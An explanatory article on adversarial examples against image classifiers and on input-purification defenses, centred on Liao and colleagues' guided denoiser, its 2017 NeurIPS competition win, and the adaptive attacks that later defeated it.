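# Denoising and input-purification defenses against adversarial examples, and what adaptive attacks did to them

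## What is an adversarial example, and why try to clean the input?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually it is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that an image classifier now labels wrongly, having labelled the original correctly. Input purification defenses process every image before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove whatever an attacker has added. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known purifier, a denoising network from Tsinghua University that won the defense track of a competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS). Within months, Athalye and Carlini (2018) had reduced the accuracy of the classifier it protected to 0%, as they reported in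 *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label of their choosing. Changes too small to see made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a classifier still got about half the digits right after they added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

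Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples work because many tiny changes to the input add up. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. If an attacker shifts each one by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by ε times the average size of the weights times 150,528. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. They would typically move the output by only ε times the weight size times 388, the square root of 150,528, if all the weights were equal in size. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

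### The budget and the score

Any classifier fails if the attacker may change the image without limit, so a claim of robustness must state a limit. The usual limit is the L∞ budget, written ε, which is the most the attacker may change any single value in the image. Digital images commonly store a pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 4/255 lets a red value of 120 move anywhere between 116 and 124, about 1.6% of the full range in either direction. A value of 2 can only move between 0 and 6, since values can't be negative. The attacker may change every value of every pixel by up to this amount at once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to 16/255 and below because they judged that people notice such changes only as slight noise, if at all.

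(Papers that scale pixel values from 0 to 1 write 8/255 as 0.031.) L∞ distance is a convenient but rough measure of how different two images look to a person. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can exceed a budget of 16/255 many times over, though people would hardly notice the change.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. The difference matters on ImageNet, a large photograph collection widely used to test image classifiers, because many of its thousand categories are similar. An untargeted attack there can succeed by making the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore used targeted attacks on ImageNet. They added that defenders, by contrast,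 must make the harder case that even untargeted attacks fail.

Defenses are scored by robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (2020) defines as the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, and calculating the score exactly is NP-hard (no known method stays feasible as the problem grows) even for a network with a single layer. Researchers instead report accuracy under particular attacks, which gives an upper bound. If one attack fools a classifier on 400 of 1,000 images, the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a second attack fools it on 300 of the other 600, the bound drops to 30%. Further attacks can only lower the bound, so a high figure may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defense. Images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack also count against the score, as *RobustBlack*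 (2024) notes in relating robust accuracy to an attack's success rate.

### How an attack uses the gradient

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The adjustments are based on the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up a little. An attacker does the same calculation but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. This gives one number for each value in the image, such as the red value of a pixel. Slightly raising a value whose number is positive, or lowering one whose number is negative, makes the correct label less likely. Training software computes all these numbers in a single backward pass, so each step of the attack takes little compute.

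Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, J the loss and ∇ₓ J the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size, because an L∞ budget limits each pixel value separately and the attacker gains nothing by changing a value by less than the limit. With a budget of 4/255, each value moves up or down by 4 (unless it reaches 0 or 255 first).

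The trouble with a single step is that the gradient describes the loss at the starting image, and a few units away the best direction may have changed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient at each:

x₀ = x, then xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)) )

Clip moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. They set the step α to 1 and, for a budget of 16/255, took 20 steps. They then attacked Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step attack roughly halved its accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but did little better until the budget passed 32/255. The iterated attacks made finer changes and fooled the classifier more often. To aim for a chosen label, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step,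 which lowers the loss for that label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack today, adds a random start to the older iterated attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) began each run at a random point inside the budget, and could run the attack again from another point if the first run failed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call the name confusing because the older attack projects back into the budget in the same way. Mądry and colleagues ran the search on five images from 100,000 random starts each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from small images, and the conjecture is of little use where a defense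 has made the gradients unreliable.

### Transfer, and what different attackers know

All of this assumes that the attacker has the network's weights, but attackers often don't need them, because adversarial examples transfer. An image altered to fool one network tends to fool others, even networks with a different design or training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and computed untargeted attacks on one network at a time. The other four classified between 5% and 39% of the altered images correctly. The changes were large, though, averaging about 23 on the 0–255 scale, which is more than a budget of 16/255 permits. Targeted attacks almost never made the other networks give the chosen label until Liu and colleagues computed them on several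 networks together. Images made that way also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data the researchers had never seen.

Within ordinary perturbation budgets, transferred attacks are weaker than direct ones. In tests by Liao and colleagues, an undefended Inception v3 had 76.7% accuracy on clean images. Attacks computed on a related network, Inception v4, reduced its accuracy to 61.2% at a budget of 4/255 and to 41.0% at 16/255. Attacks computed on Inception v3 itself, or on a group of networks that included it, reduced its accuracy to about 14% at either budget.

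Attackers therefore differ mainly in what they know, and four kinds recur in the literature on purification.

- The oblivious attacker has the classifier's weights but does not know that a defense stands in front of it, and so computes the attack on the bare classifier.
- The black-box attacker without queries has no weights and cannot try images out on the system. What remains is a transfer attack, computed on other models (preferably several at once) and submitted blind.
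- The black-box attacker with queries can also send in images and read the answers. One use of the answers is to train a substitute, a private copy of the target, and attack that. Another is to search for an adversarial image directly without any gradient, which generally takes longer per image.
- The white-box attacker knows the whole system, defense included, and can compute gradients through all of it. If the defense uses random numbers, this attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draw.

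An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense. The attacker does not need the model's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) includes an attacker who knows only the type of defense and how it was trained. This attacker trains a similar system on separate data, attacks that copy, and relies on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the original.

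An oblivious attacker knows more about the classifier than a black-box attacker does but less about the defense, so a system may withstand one and fail against the other. These terms have caused confusion. Liao and colleagues reported results against "white-box" attacks, but acknowledged in a footnote that the attacks were oblivious in Carlini and Wagner's sense. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attacks "is not useful". They argued that Carlini and Wagner had defined such a weak attacker only to show that some defenses fail even against it, and that any serious attacker will at least consider that the classifier may be defended. This seems right, and it also matters for black-box claims, since an attacker without the weights may still know that a denoiser is in use.

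### Why clean the input?

The main alternative is to change the classifier. Adversarial training attacks the network while it trains and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack on MNIST, and the error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its general form, a minimum over a maximum:

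min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst permitted change δ to each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ against those worst cases. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy against a white-box PGD attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later tried to break it at a budget of 0.031 and left it at 47%, a respectable result for a defense. But every training step must run an attack, which adds computation, and in 2017 the practical versions for ImageNet used only weak one-step attacks. A network trained this way may also have little resistance to kinds of changes it did not see in training.

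A purifier cleans the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. The defended system computes f(g(x)), where f is the classifier and g is the purifier, which should return almost the same image it received. The classifier's owner doesn't have to repeat a long training run, and the purifier can need much less training data. Liao and colleagues trained theirs on 30,000 clean photographs, while the adversarially trained network they compared it with used 1.2 million. One purifier might also protect several classifiers, because removing a perturbation that fools all of them should help all of them. Liao and colleagues found that a denoiser trained with one classifier also protected another.

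Cleaning the input also appeals because many adversarial perturbations look like fine-grained noise to people, and methods for removing noise from images are old and well developed. This resemblance was probably the strongest attraction of the approach, but it is also the weakest part of the case for it. Kurakin and colleagues suggest in their competition report that the resemblance may be partly due to human eyesight, which picks out fine detail, because blurring a perturbation often reveals a good deal of coarse structure as well. Camera noise also doesn't depend on the method used to remove it, whereas an attacker who knows about the cleaner can take it into account.

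Attempts to clean adversarial inputs began soon after adversarial examples were discovered. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first tried blurring MNIST digits. On one convolutional network, a wide blur cut the error on adversarial images from 100% to 43.8% but raised the error on clean ones from 0.9% to 4.0%. They did much better with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer and reconstructs it. They trained it to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and to leave clean digits unchanged. It corrected at least 90% of the errors caused by the attack, even on classifiers other than the one whose adversarial examples it had trained on. An autoencoder trained to remove only random noise did nearly as well in several cases. However, attacking the autoencoder and classifier together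 took even smaller changes to the image than attacking the classifier alone.

Later defenses used simpler filters. Osadchy and colleagues passed images through median, averaging and Gaussian filters, which smooth each pixel towards its neighbours. Das and colleagues used JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space and might discard the perturbation too. MagNet, by Meng and Chen, added a detector that checks whether an input looks adversarial before the system reshapes it to resemble clean data. Liao and colleagues reviewed these methods before proposing their own, and objected that researchers had usually tested them on small images. A method that can redraw an MNIST digit, which has 784 grey pixels and an empty background, may ruin a photograph.

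## How does the high-level representation guided denoiser work?

Liao and colleagues, who released their paper in December 2017 and published it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2018, first trained a network to restore the pixels of attacked photographs. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, it removed more than half of the added noise, but the classifier still got 86% of the images wrong. The guided denoiser uses the same network with a different training target.

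### A network that predicts the noise

Liao and colleagues suspected that adversarial training is needlessly hard because one network must learn both to classify and to resist attacks. They put a separate network in front of a pretrained Inception v3 and trained the new network only to estimate the adversarial perturbation.

The denoiser's design started from the autoencoder that Gu and Rigazio had tried on handwritten digits, rebuilt with convolutional layers to suit photographs. The autoencoder's narrow middle layer can hold enough information to reconstruct a digit, but a photograph has fine detail at many scales, and much of it is lost there. The design therefore moved to the U-net, which other researchers had developed to outline structures in medical images.

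The denoiser's U-net has two halves. The first half has five blocks of convolutional layers, and the last four of these each reduce the width and height of their input by half. The second half has four blocks that enlarge the result step by step. Each of these four blocks also receives, through a lateral connection, the output of the first-half block that works at the same resolution. Fine detail can then bypass the low-resolution middle of the network and be combined with the coarse information.

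The network's output is a map of corrections rather than a picture. If x* is the attacked image and dx̂ the network's estimate of the perturbation, the cleaned image is

x̂ = x* − dx̂

A small correction is easier to learn than a whole photograph, and a network that predicted no noise at all would simply pass the image through. To train it, Liao and colleagues first used the obvious loss, the sum of the absolute differences between the cleaned image and the original photograph x:

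L = ‖x − x̂‖₁

This is the pixel-guided denoiser.

### Less noise and no fewer mistakes

The researchers tested the denoiser on two sets of attacked images. Both sets start from the same 10,000 photographs, ten for each ImageNet class, and include a one-step attack and a four-step iterated attack at budgets of 4/255 and 16/255. For the first set, they computed the attacks on the undefended Inception v3 and on a group of three networks that included it. They call this set "white-box", but the attacks are oblivious, meaning they don't take the denoiser into account. For the second, black-box set, they computed the attacks on Inception v4, which they had kept out of the training.

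For each case on the clean and oblivious images, the table gives the average distance from the original photograph, in the paper's scaled pixel units, and the classifier's accuracy.

| Denoiser | Clean images | Oblivious, 4/255 | Oblivious, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 76.7% | 0.0177 / 14.5% | 0.0437 / 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 / 58.3% | 0.0359 / 51.4% | 0.0360 / 36.7% |
| Pixel-guided U-net | 0.0150 / 75.3% | 0.0140 / 20.0% | 0.0164 / 13.8% |

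The U-net brought images much closer to the originals than the autoencoder did, but this did little for the classifier's accuracy. At 16/255, it cut the distance from the original by 62%, yet accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. At 4/255, the autoencoder left images twice as far from the originals as the attack had, but the classifier got 51.4% of them right, compared with 20.0% with the U-net. The U-net's small gain at 4/255 came mostly from the weaker attack. Liao and colleagues report in their supplement that it raised accuracy only from 7.4% to 8.9% against the iterated attack.

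The distances may explain this. The autoencoder's output lies about 0.036 from the original whether the input is clean or attacked at either budget, so nearly all of that error must be photographic detail that the middle layer could not carry. Losing this detail probably removed much of the perturbation too, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 18 points. The U-net's lateral connections keep the detail, and evidently also enough of the perturbation to mislead the classifier.

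Pixel distance also measures the size of an error but not its direction. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that noise aligned with the model's weights changes the output much more than random noise of the same size, yet the pixel loss penalises both equally. A denoiser can therefore reduce its loss substantially while leaving the harmful part of the noise in the image.

The pixel-guided denoiser did help on the black-box set, raising accuracy from 61.2% to 67.5% at 4/255 and from 41.0% to 55.7% at 16/255. Transferred perturbations are weaker, so reducing them helps more.

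### Error amplification

To find out what happened to the leftover noise inside the classifier, Liao and colleagues measured the disturbance at each layer:

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here x is the clean photograph, x_p is a disturbed version of it, and f_l(x) is layer l's output for x. An E_l of 0.1 means that the disturbance changed the layer's output by a tenth of its size. The paper compared three disturbances on 30 photographs attacked at 16/255: the full attack, random noise, and the disturbance that remained after the pixel-guided denoiser. At the pixels, the remaining disturbance was far smaller than the attack. It grew through the layers, and at the top layer it was close to the full attack and far above random noise. The paper calls this the error amplification effect.

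Thirty images and one attack are weak evidence, but other researchers have since measured similar growth. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) describes the same effect and attributes it to the ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero. The convolutional layers between them tend to shrink the disturbance. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compares adversarial disturbances with random ones of the same size. In the last of the network's three stages, the random disturbances shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end. By then the adversarial disturbances, unlike the random ones, lay close to the direction that the final unit stretches most.

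Liao and colleagues described the growth as progressive, which now looks only roughly right. In *Extreme Value Preserving Networks* (2020), ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 had a big jump at the end. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured the growth from each layer to the next in twelve combinations of network and dataset. On average, the largest single step accounted for about 70% of the total. At least one step exceeded a limit based on harmless changes, such as cropping, flipping and random noise, in 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. Much of the growth therefore happens in one or two places. This makes little difference to the design of the guided denoiser, because a loss computed at the top of the classifier reflects the growth wherever it occurs.

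### Matching the classifier's response

Liao and colleagues kept the U-net and replaced the pixel loss with a loss computed inside the classifier:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

The denoiser's training loss compares the classifier's outputs for the denoised image with its outputs for the original unperturbed image, both taken at a chosen layer l near the top of the network. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of outputs.

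In each training step, the denoiser cleans an attacked image, and the classifier processes both the cleaned image and the original, unattacked image. The training program computes the difference between the classifier's two responses at layer l and backpropagates its gradient through the classifier into the denoiser. Only the denoiser's weights change, as the team also explained in the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues. The team's published code, TSAIL's *Guided-Denoise*, has separate training programs for the pixel and guided losses.

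The choice of layer gives different versions of the denoiser, and Liao and colleagues tried three.

- The feature guided denoiser uses the topmost convolutional layer, which in Inception v3 outputs 131,072 numbers per image. This gives the most detailed training signal.
- The logits guided denoiser uses the logits, the 1,000 class scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. They made this version their default.
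- The class label guided denoiser doesn't compare responses at all. It uses the classifier's ordinary loss on the cleaned image, and so it needs the correct label of every training photograph.

The feature and logits versions need only pairs of clean and attacked images, not labels. They are trained to restore the classifier's prediction for the clean image, even when that prediction is wrong. Their accuracy on attacked images should therefore peak near 76.7%, the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean images.

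### Training data

Liao and colleagues built the training set from 30,000 ImageNet photographs, thirty per class, and attacked each in seven ways. They ran the one-step attack on Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 50-layer ResNet separately, then on all three together. They also ran iterated attacks of two, four and eight steps on all three together. For each image they drew the budget at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16, in units of 1/255. This gave 210,000 attacked images and no clean ones, though images attacked with a budget of 1/255 are nearly clean.

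The denoiser trained for 20 to 30 passes through this set, so it processed at most 6.3 million images. The adversarially trained network used for comparison needed about 200 passes through 1.2 million photographs, or 240 million images. Each image takes more computation when it runs through both a denoiser and a classifier, but the total is still much lower. Attacking the training images only once, in advance, reduces computation further.

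The same choice is also a weakness, because the denoiser was never trained on attacks adapted to it. Its training perturbations were all generated from the undefended networks and did not change as the denoiser improved. The method has no counterpart to the inner maximization in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

### The published accuracies

Liao and colleagues compared their denoisers with an Inception v3 trained by ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier partly on adversarial examples computed on other networks. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had proposed this method in 2017, and it was then the leading defense on ImageNet. All figures in the table are accuracies.

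| Defense | Clean | Oblivious, 4/255 | Oblivious, 16/255 | Black-box, 4/255 | Black-box, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature guided denoiser | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logits guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
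| Class label guided denoiser | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

With the same U-net and the same training images, changing the loss raised accuracy on the oblivious set at 16/255 from 13.8% to 69.2%. The denoiser lowered accuracy on clean images by half a point. When Liao and colleagues measured the disturbance layer by layer again, the logits version had reduced it to roughly the level of random noise at the top of the classifier.

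The denoiser's lead over adversarial training was about ten points on each set at 16/255, but smaller at the low budget (5.4 points on the oblivious set and 2.7 on the black-box set). Both sets favoured the denoiser somewhat. The oblivious set differed from the training set only in its photographs, since it used the same attack methods on the same networks. The black-box set also changed the source network, but still used the one-step attack and its iterated form.

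The denoiser's results were less favorable in a harder black-box test in the supplement, where Liao and colleagues computed attacks on five networks at once, one of them adversarially trained. Against the one-step attack at 16/255, the logits version scored 70.5% and the adversarially trained network 50.2%. Against an eight-step attack, the scores were 69.2% and 67.6% at 4/255, and 59.4% and 59.3% at 16/255. They concluded that the denoiser still won "by a large margin", which is true only of the one-step attacks. The eight-step results are more informative, because an attacker who can compute one gradient step can compute eight.

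In the supplement, Liao and colleagues also report that the adversarially trained network scored 71.4% and 61.7% against oblivious attacks computed on the network itself, slightly better than against attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3. This is odd, because attacks computed on a network should lower its score at least as much as attacks computed on a related one. The result suggests that the network's gradients were a poor guide for the attacker, and that its scores overstated its robustness.

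Liao and colleagues called the differences between their three versions insignificant, but at 16/255 on the oblivious set, the class-label version led the feature version by 5.8 points, too much to be chance on 20,000 images. The class-label version also did better on some attacked images than on clean ones, with 76.2% against the one-step attack at 4/255 and 74.9% on clean photographs, according to their supplement. One possible reason is that an attack starts from the label it is meant to avoid, so the perturbation carries a trace of that label, which a denoiser trained with labels on the same kind of attack can learn to use. Researchers had already seen a similar problem, called label leaking, in adversarial training. The advantage disappeared on attacks computed on Inception v4.

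### Does it remove noise at all?

Liao and colleagues found that the guided denoiser's output is further from the original photograph in pixel values than the attacked image is. In enlarged views of one example, the pixel-guided denoiser had visibly reduced the noise, while the logits-guided denoiser had added more.

They then plotted each denoiser's correction at each pixel value against the true perturbation there and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 with no scatter would mean perfect removal. The pixel-guided denoiser's slope was below 1, so it removed only part of the perturbation. The logits-guided denoiser's slope was above 1, so it overcorrected on average, and the points scattered widely around the line because its corrections at individual pixels were often well off.

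The low slope explains some, but not all, of the pixel-guided denoiser's failure. In the supplement, Liao and colleagues doubled its correction, which brought the slope close to 1. Accuracy on the oblivious set rose from 20.0% to 40.7% at 4/255 and from 13.8% to 50.8% at 16/255, while accuracy on clean images fell from 75.3% to 73.7%. At 16/255, this closed about two thirds of the gap to the logits-guided version without retraining.

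Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser works in two ways. It cancels part of the perturbation, as shown by the strong correlation between its correction and the true noise. It also adds a perturbation of its own that pushes the classifier towards the right answer. They therefore suggested seeing it as an "anti-adversarial transformer", which makes an attacked image easy to classify without necessarily cleaning it.

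There is good evidence that the denoiser cancels the attack, but only indirect evidence that it also adds a favourable perturbation. The logits loss constrains only 1,000 numbers per image, while Inception v3 takes in 268,203. Many different images therefore produce nearly the same scores, and the loss doesn't favour the one closest to the original photograph. Some of the extra pixel noise may do nothing useful, since classifiers tolerate a fair amount of random noise. To find out whether it helps, someone would have to split the correction into the part that cancels the attack and the rest, then test the rest alone.

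Later work also suggests that a purifier can help the classifier without bringing the image closer to the original. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) studied purifiers built from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. These purifiers make classifiers harder to attack, but on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, one of them increased the average distance from the original from 1.08 to 3.64.

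The denoiser protects the classifier by making small, well-aimed pixel changes, so it depends on the same sensitivity that attackers exploit. Athalye and Carlini later found adversarial perturbations that passed through the denoiser and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

### Other classifiers and unseen classes

The denoiser's corrections seem to transfer between networks, as adversarial perturbations do. Liao and colleagues put the denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, which has a different architecture. At 16/255, the ResNet's accuracy on the oblivious set rose from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% it reached with a denoiser trained on the ResNet itself. On the black-box set, it rose from 48.6% to 72.7%, compared with 74.6% for the denoiser trained on the ResNet. The Inception v3 denoiser lowered the ResNet's accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point.

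Borrowing a denoiser trained with another classifier doesn't always work so well. In the supplement, Liao and colleagues trained a second denoiser, guided by the adversarially trained Inception v3. They passed each image through both denoisers, gave both cleaned copies to both classifiers, and averaged the four sets of scores. Accuracy on the oblivious set at 4/255 was 69.9%, compared with 75.6% when they used only the original denoiser with the same two classifiers. The second denoiser presumably protected the ordinary Inception v3 badly. The classifier that guided it was already fairly resistant to these attacks, so leftover noise would have added little to the training loss, which would have pushed the denoiser less to remove it.

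They also tested whether the denoiser had just memorised how particular objects look. They trained it on photographs from 750 of ImageNet's classes and tested it on the other 250. Its accuracy on the oblivious set was 73.9% at 4/255 and 65.7% at 16/255, where the undefended classifier scored about 15%. The result is convincing for the denoiser itself, although Inception v3, which guided the training, had already learned all 1,000 classes. It fits the idea that the denoiser responds much more to the patterns that attacks leave than to the subject of the picture.

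That makes the choice of attacks crucial, and none of these tests changed the attack method. Liao and colleagues acknowledged that how well the denoiser works depends on how well its training set represents the attacks used against it. They proposed adding other kinds of attack to the training set, and perhaps having another neural network generate new ones during training.

Liao and colleagues' best combination gave each classifier its own denoiser. The ordinary Inception v3 received images from the denoiser it had guided, the adversarially trained one received images from the other denoiser, and the system averaged their scores. They reported 78.6% accuracy on clean images and, at 16/255, 73.4% on the oblivious set and 75.7% on the black-box set, better than either pair alone. Their competition entry used the same design with four classifiers and four denoisers.

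## How did the denoiser win the 2017 NeurIPS competition?

Liao and colleagues had chosen the attacks in all the tests so far, but in the competition their defense faced attacks from other teams that were trying to win. Google Brain organized the contest, and Kurakin and colleagues explained the reasons for it in their report. A defense may withstand every attack its proposer prepared and still fail against one that nobody expected. A proof would settle the matter, but deep networks are hard to analyse mathematically. A contest between independent teams is less conclusive than a proof, but closer to real conditions than a test by the defense's own designers. NeurIPS ran a competition track for the first time in 2017 and, according to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), accepted five of 23 proposals.

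### The rules

The contest had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. Teams uploaded programs through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and the organizers ran them. An attack program received images and a perturbation budget and returned altered images. In the targeted track it also received the label to aim for. A defense program received images and returned labels. The attackers didn't know which classifiers they would face and couldn't send them trial images, so every attack was a transfer attack.

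The organizers collected new photographs that fit ImageNet's categories, so that no team could have tuned its entry to them. They gave out 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. They labeled the photographs with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand.

In the final, the organizers split the 5,000 images into 50 batches of 100 and drew a budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Every attack processed every batch, and they reduced any pixel change that exceeded the budget to the limit. Every defense then labelled all the altered images.

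Each program had at most 500 seconds per batch of 100 images. The three leading untargeted attacks had median times between 421 and 497 seconds. The limit kept the total computation manageable, because each defense had to label the output of every attack. Even the winning defense, which took about 51 seconds per batch, needed roughly 100 hours of machine time for the final. The organizers spread the work over 100 rented machines.

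A defense earned one point for each altered image it labelled correctly, and its score was the average:

score(d) = 1/(|A|·N) · Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

Here d is the defense, A is the set of attacks that counted toward the score, and N is the number of images. Iₖ is the k-th image, yₖ is its correct label, and a(Iₖ) is the version of the image that attack a produced. The bracket equals 1 if the defense gave the correct label and 0 otherwise. An attack earned one point for each image on which it fooled a defense, averaged over all the defenses.

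This formula gives every attack the same weight, whether it fooled nearly every defense or hardly any. It leaves out unaltered images, so a defense lost no points directly for mislabelling clean photographs. Any attack that crashed or ran out of time on an image was dropped from A, so no defense gained or lost points from these failures.

The contest opened in early July 2017. The organizers held optional development rounds on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, which were scored on the development images and let teams compare their programs with their rivals'. Only the final round counted, and teams could submit entries for it until 1 October. In all three tracks, the best entry's lead over the organizers' sample programs grew from round to round. The final had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

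### The winning entry

The Tsinghua team entered all three tracks as TSAIL and won them all. The programme for the conference session (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017, in *Competition I*) lists Yinpeng Dong, Fangzhou Liao and Tianyu Pang as speakers for both the winning attack and the winning defense.

The defense put a separate denoiser in front of each of four public classifiers and averaged the classifiers' logits. Two of them, an Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet v2, were trained with ensemble adversarial training, which Liao and colleagues used as their main comparison. The other two, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101, had standard training.

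The entry differed from the default version in the team's paper. It used the feature guided denoiser, although the team preferred the logits version in the paper. The team trained it on 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterated attacks computed on many networks at once, compared with seven in the paper's experiments. Every training attack had a budget of 16/255, while the experiments drew budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. According to the competition report, the training set was also smaller, with 20,000 photographs instead of 30,000.

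Training only at the largest budget was risky because the organizers drew budgets as low as 4/255, and a denoiser trained only on strong perturbations might overcorrect weak ones. The final score suggests that this did little harm on average, but the organizers did not publish separate results for each budget.

Attackers could download the classifiers but not the denoisers. Several leading attack teams computed their attacks on some of the same networks. The Tsinghua team's own untargeted attack, Sangxia Huang's second-placed attack and the fourth-placed attack from the company Preferred Networks all used the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. Two of the three also used adversarially trained Inception v3 networks. None of them used ResNet-152 or ResNeXt-101.

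This overlap probably explains much of the best baseline's poor result. The baseline was that same Inception-ResNet v2 with no input processing. Anyone could download its weights and compute an attack on it directly, which made the "black-box" contest close to a white-box one for this entry. The runner-up, a team called iyswim, put random resizing and padding in front of the same network, averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each image, and raised the score from 77.3% to 92.4%. Much of the benefit of processing the input may therefore have come from attackers not knowing how it was processed.

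The denoisers may have had another advantage because their team already knew the design of one attack they faced. The Tsinghua team won both attack tracks with an iterated attack that accumulates the gradient over its steps, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) describe in detail in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. The scoring formula did not exclude a team's own attacks, so the denoisers faced this one too, and the other defense teams faced it without knowing its design.

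It is hard to tell how much the denoisers contributed to the win. Averaging four classifiers also helps, and two of the four were already fairly resistant to transferred attacks. The competition scored only the complete system, so its results don't show how the same four classifiers would have done without denoisers.

### The results

The organizers published the scores of the top five defenses, of the best baseline and of one lower-ranked entry. After the contest they also calculated a worst-case score for every defense, its accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

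worst(d) = 1/N · minₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

The table gives both, with the median time each defense took to label 100 images.

| Rank | Defense | Average score | Worst-case score | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL (Tsinghua) | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 129 |
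| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 |

The denoiser won clearly by the contest's own measure. Liao and colleagues wrote that they "significantly outperformed other methods", which is a fair claim about the average. The denoiser's 3.0-point lead over second place was more than twice the gap between second and fifth. It mislabelled 4.7% of the images, compared with 7.6% for the runner-up and 22.7% for the baseline. It was also the fastest of the top five, using about a tenth of the permitted time even though each image passed through eight networks.

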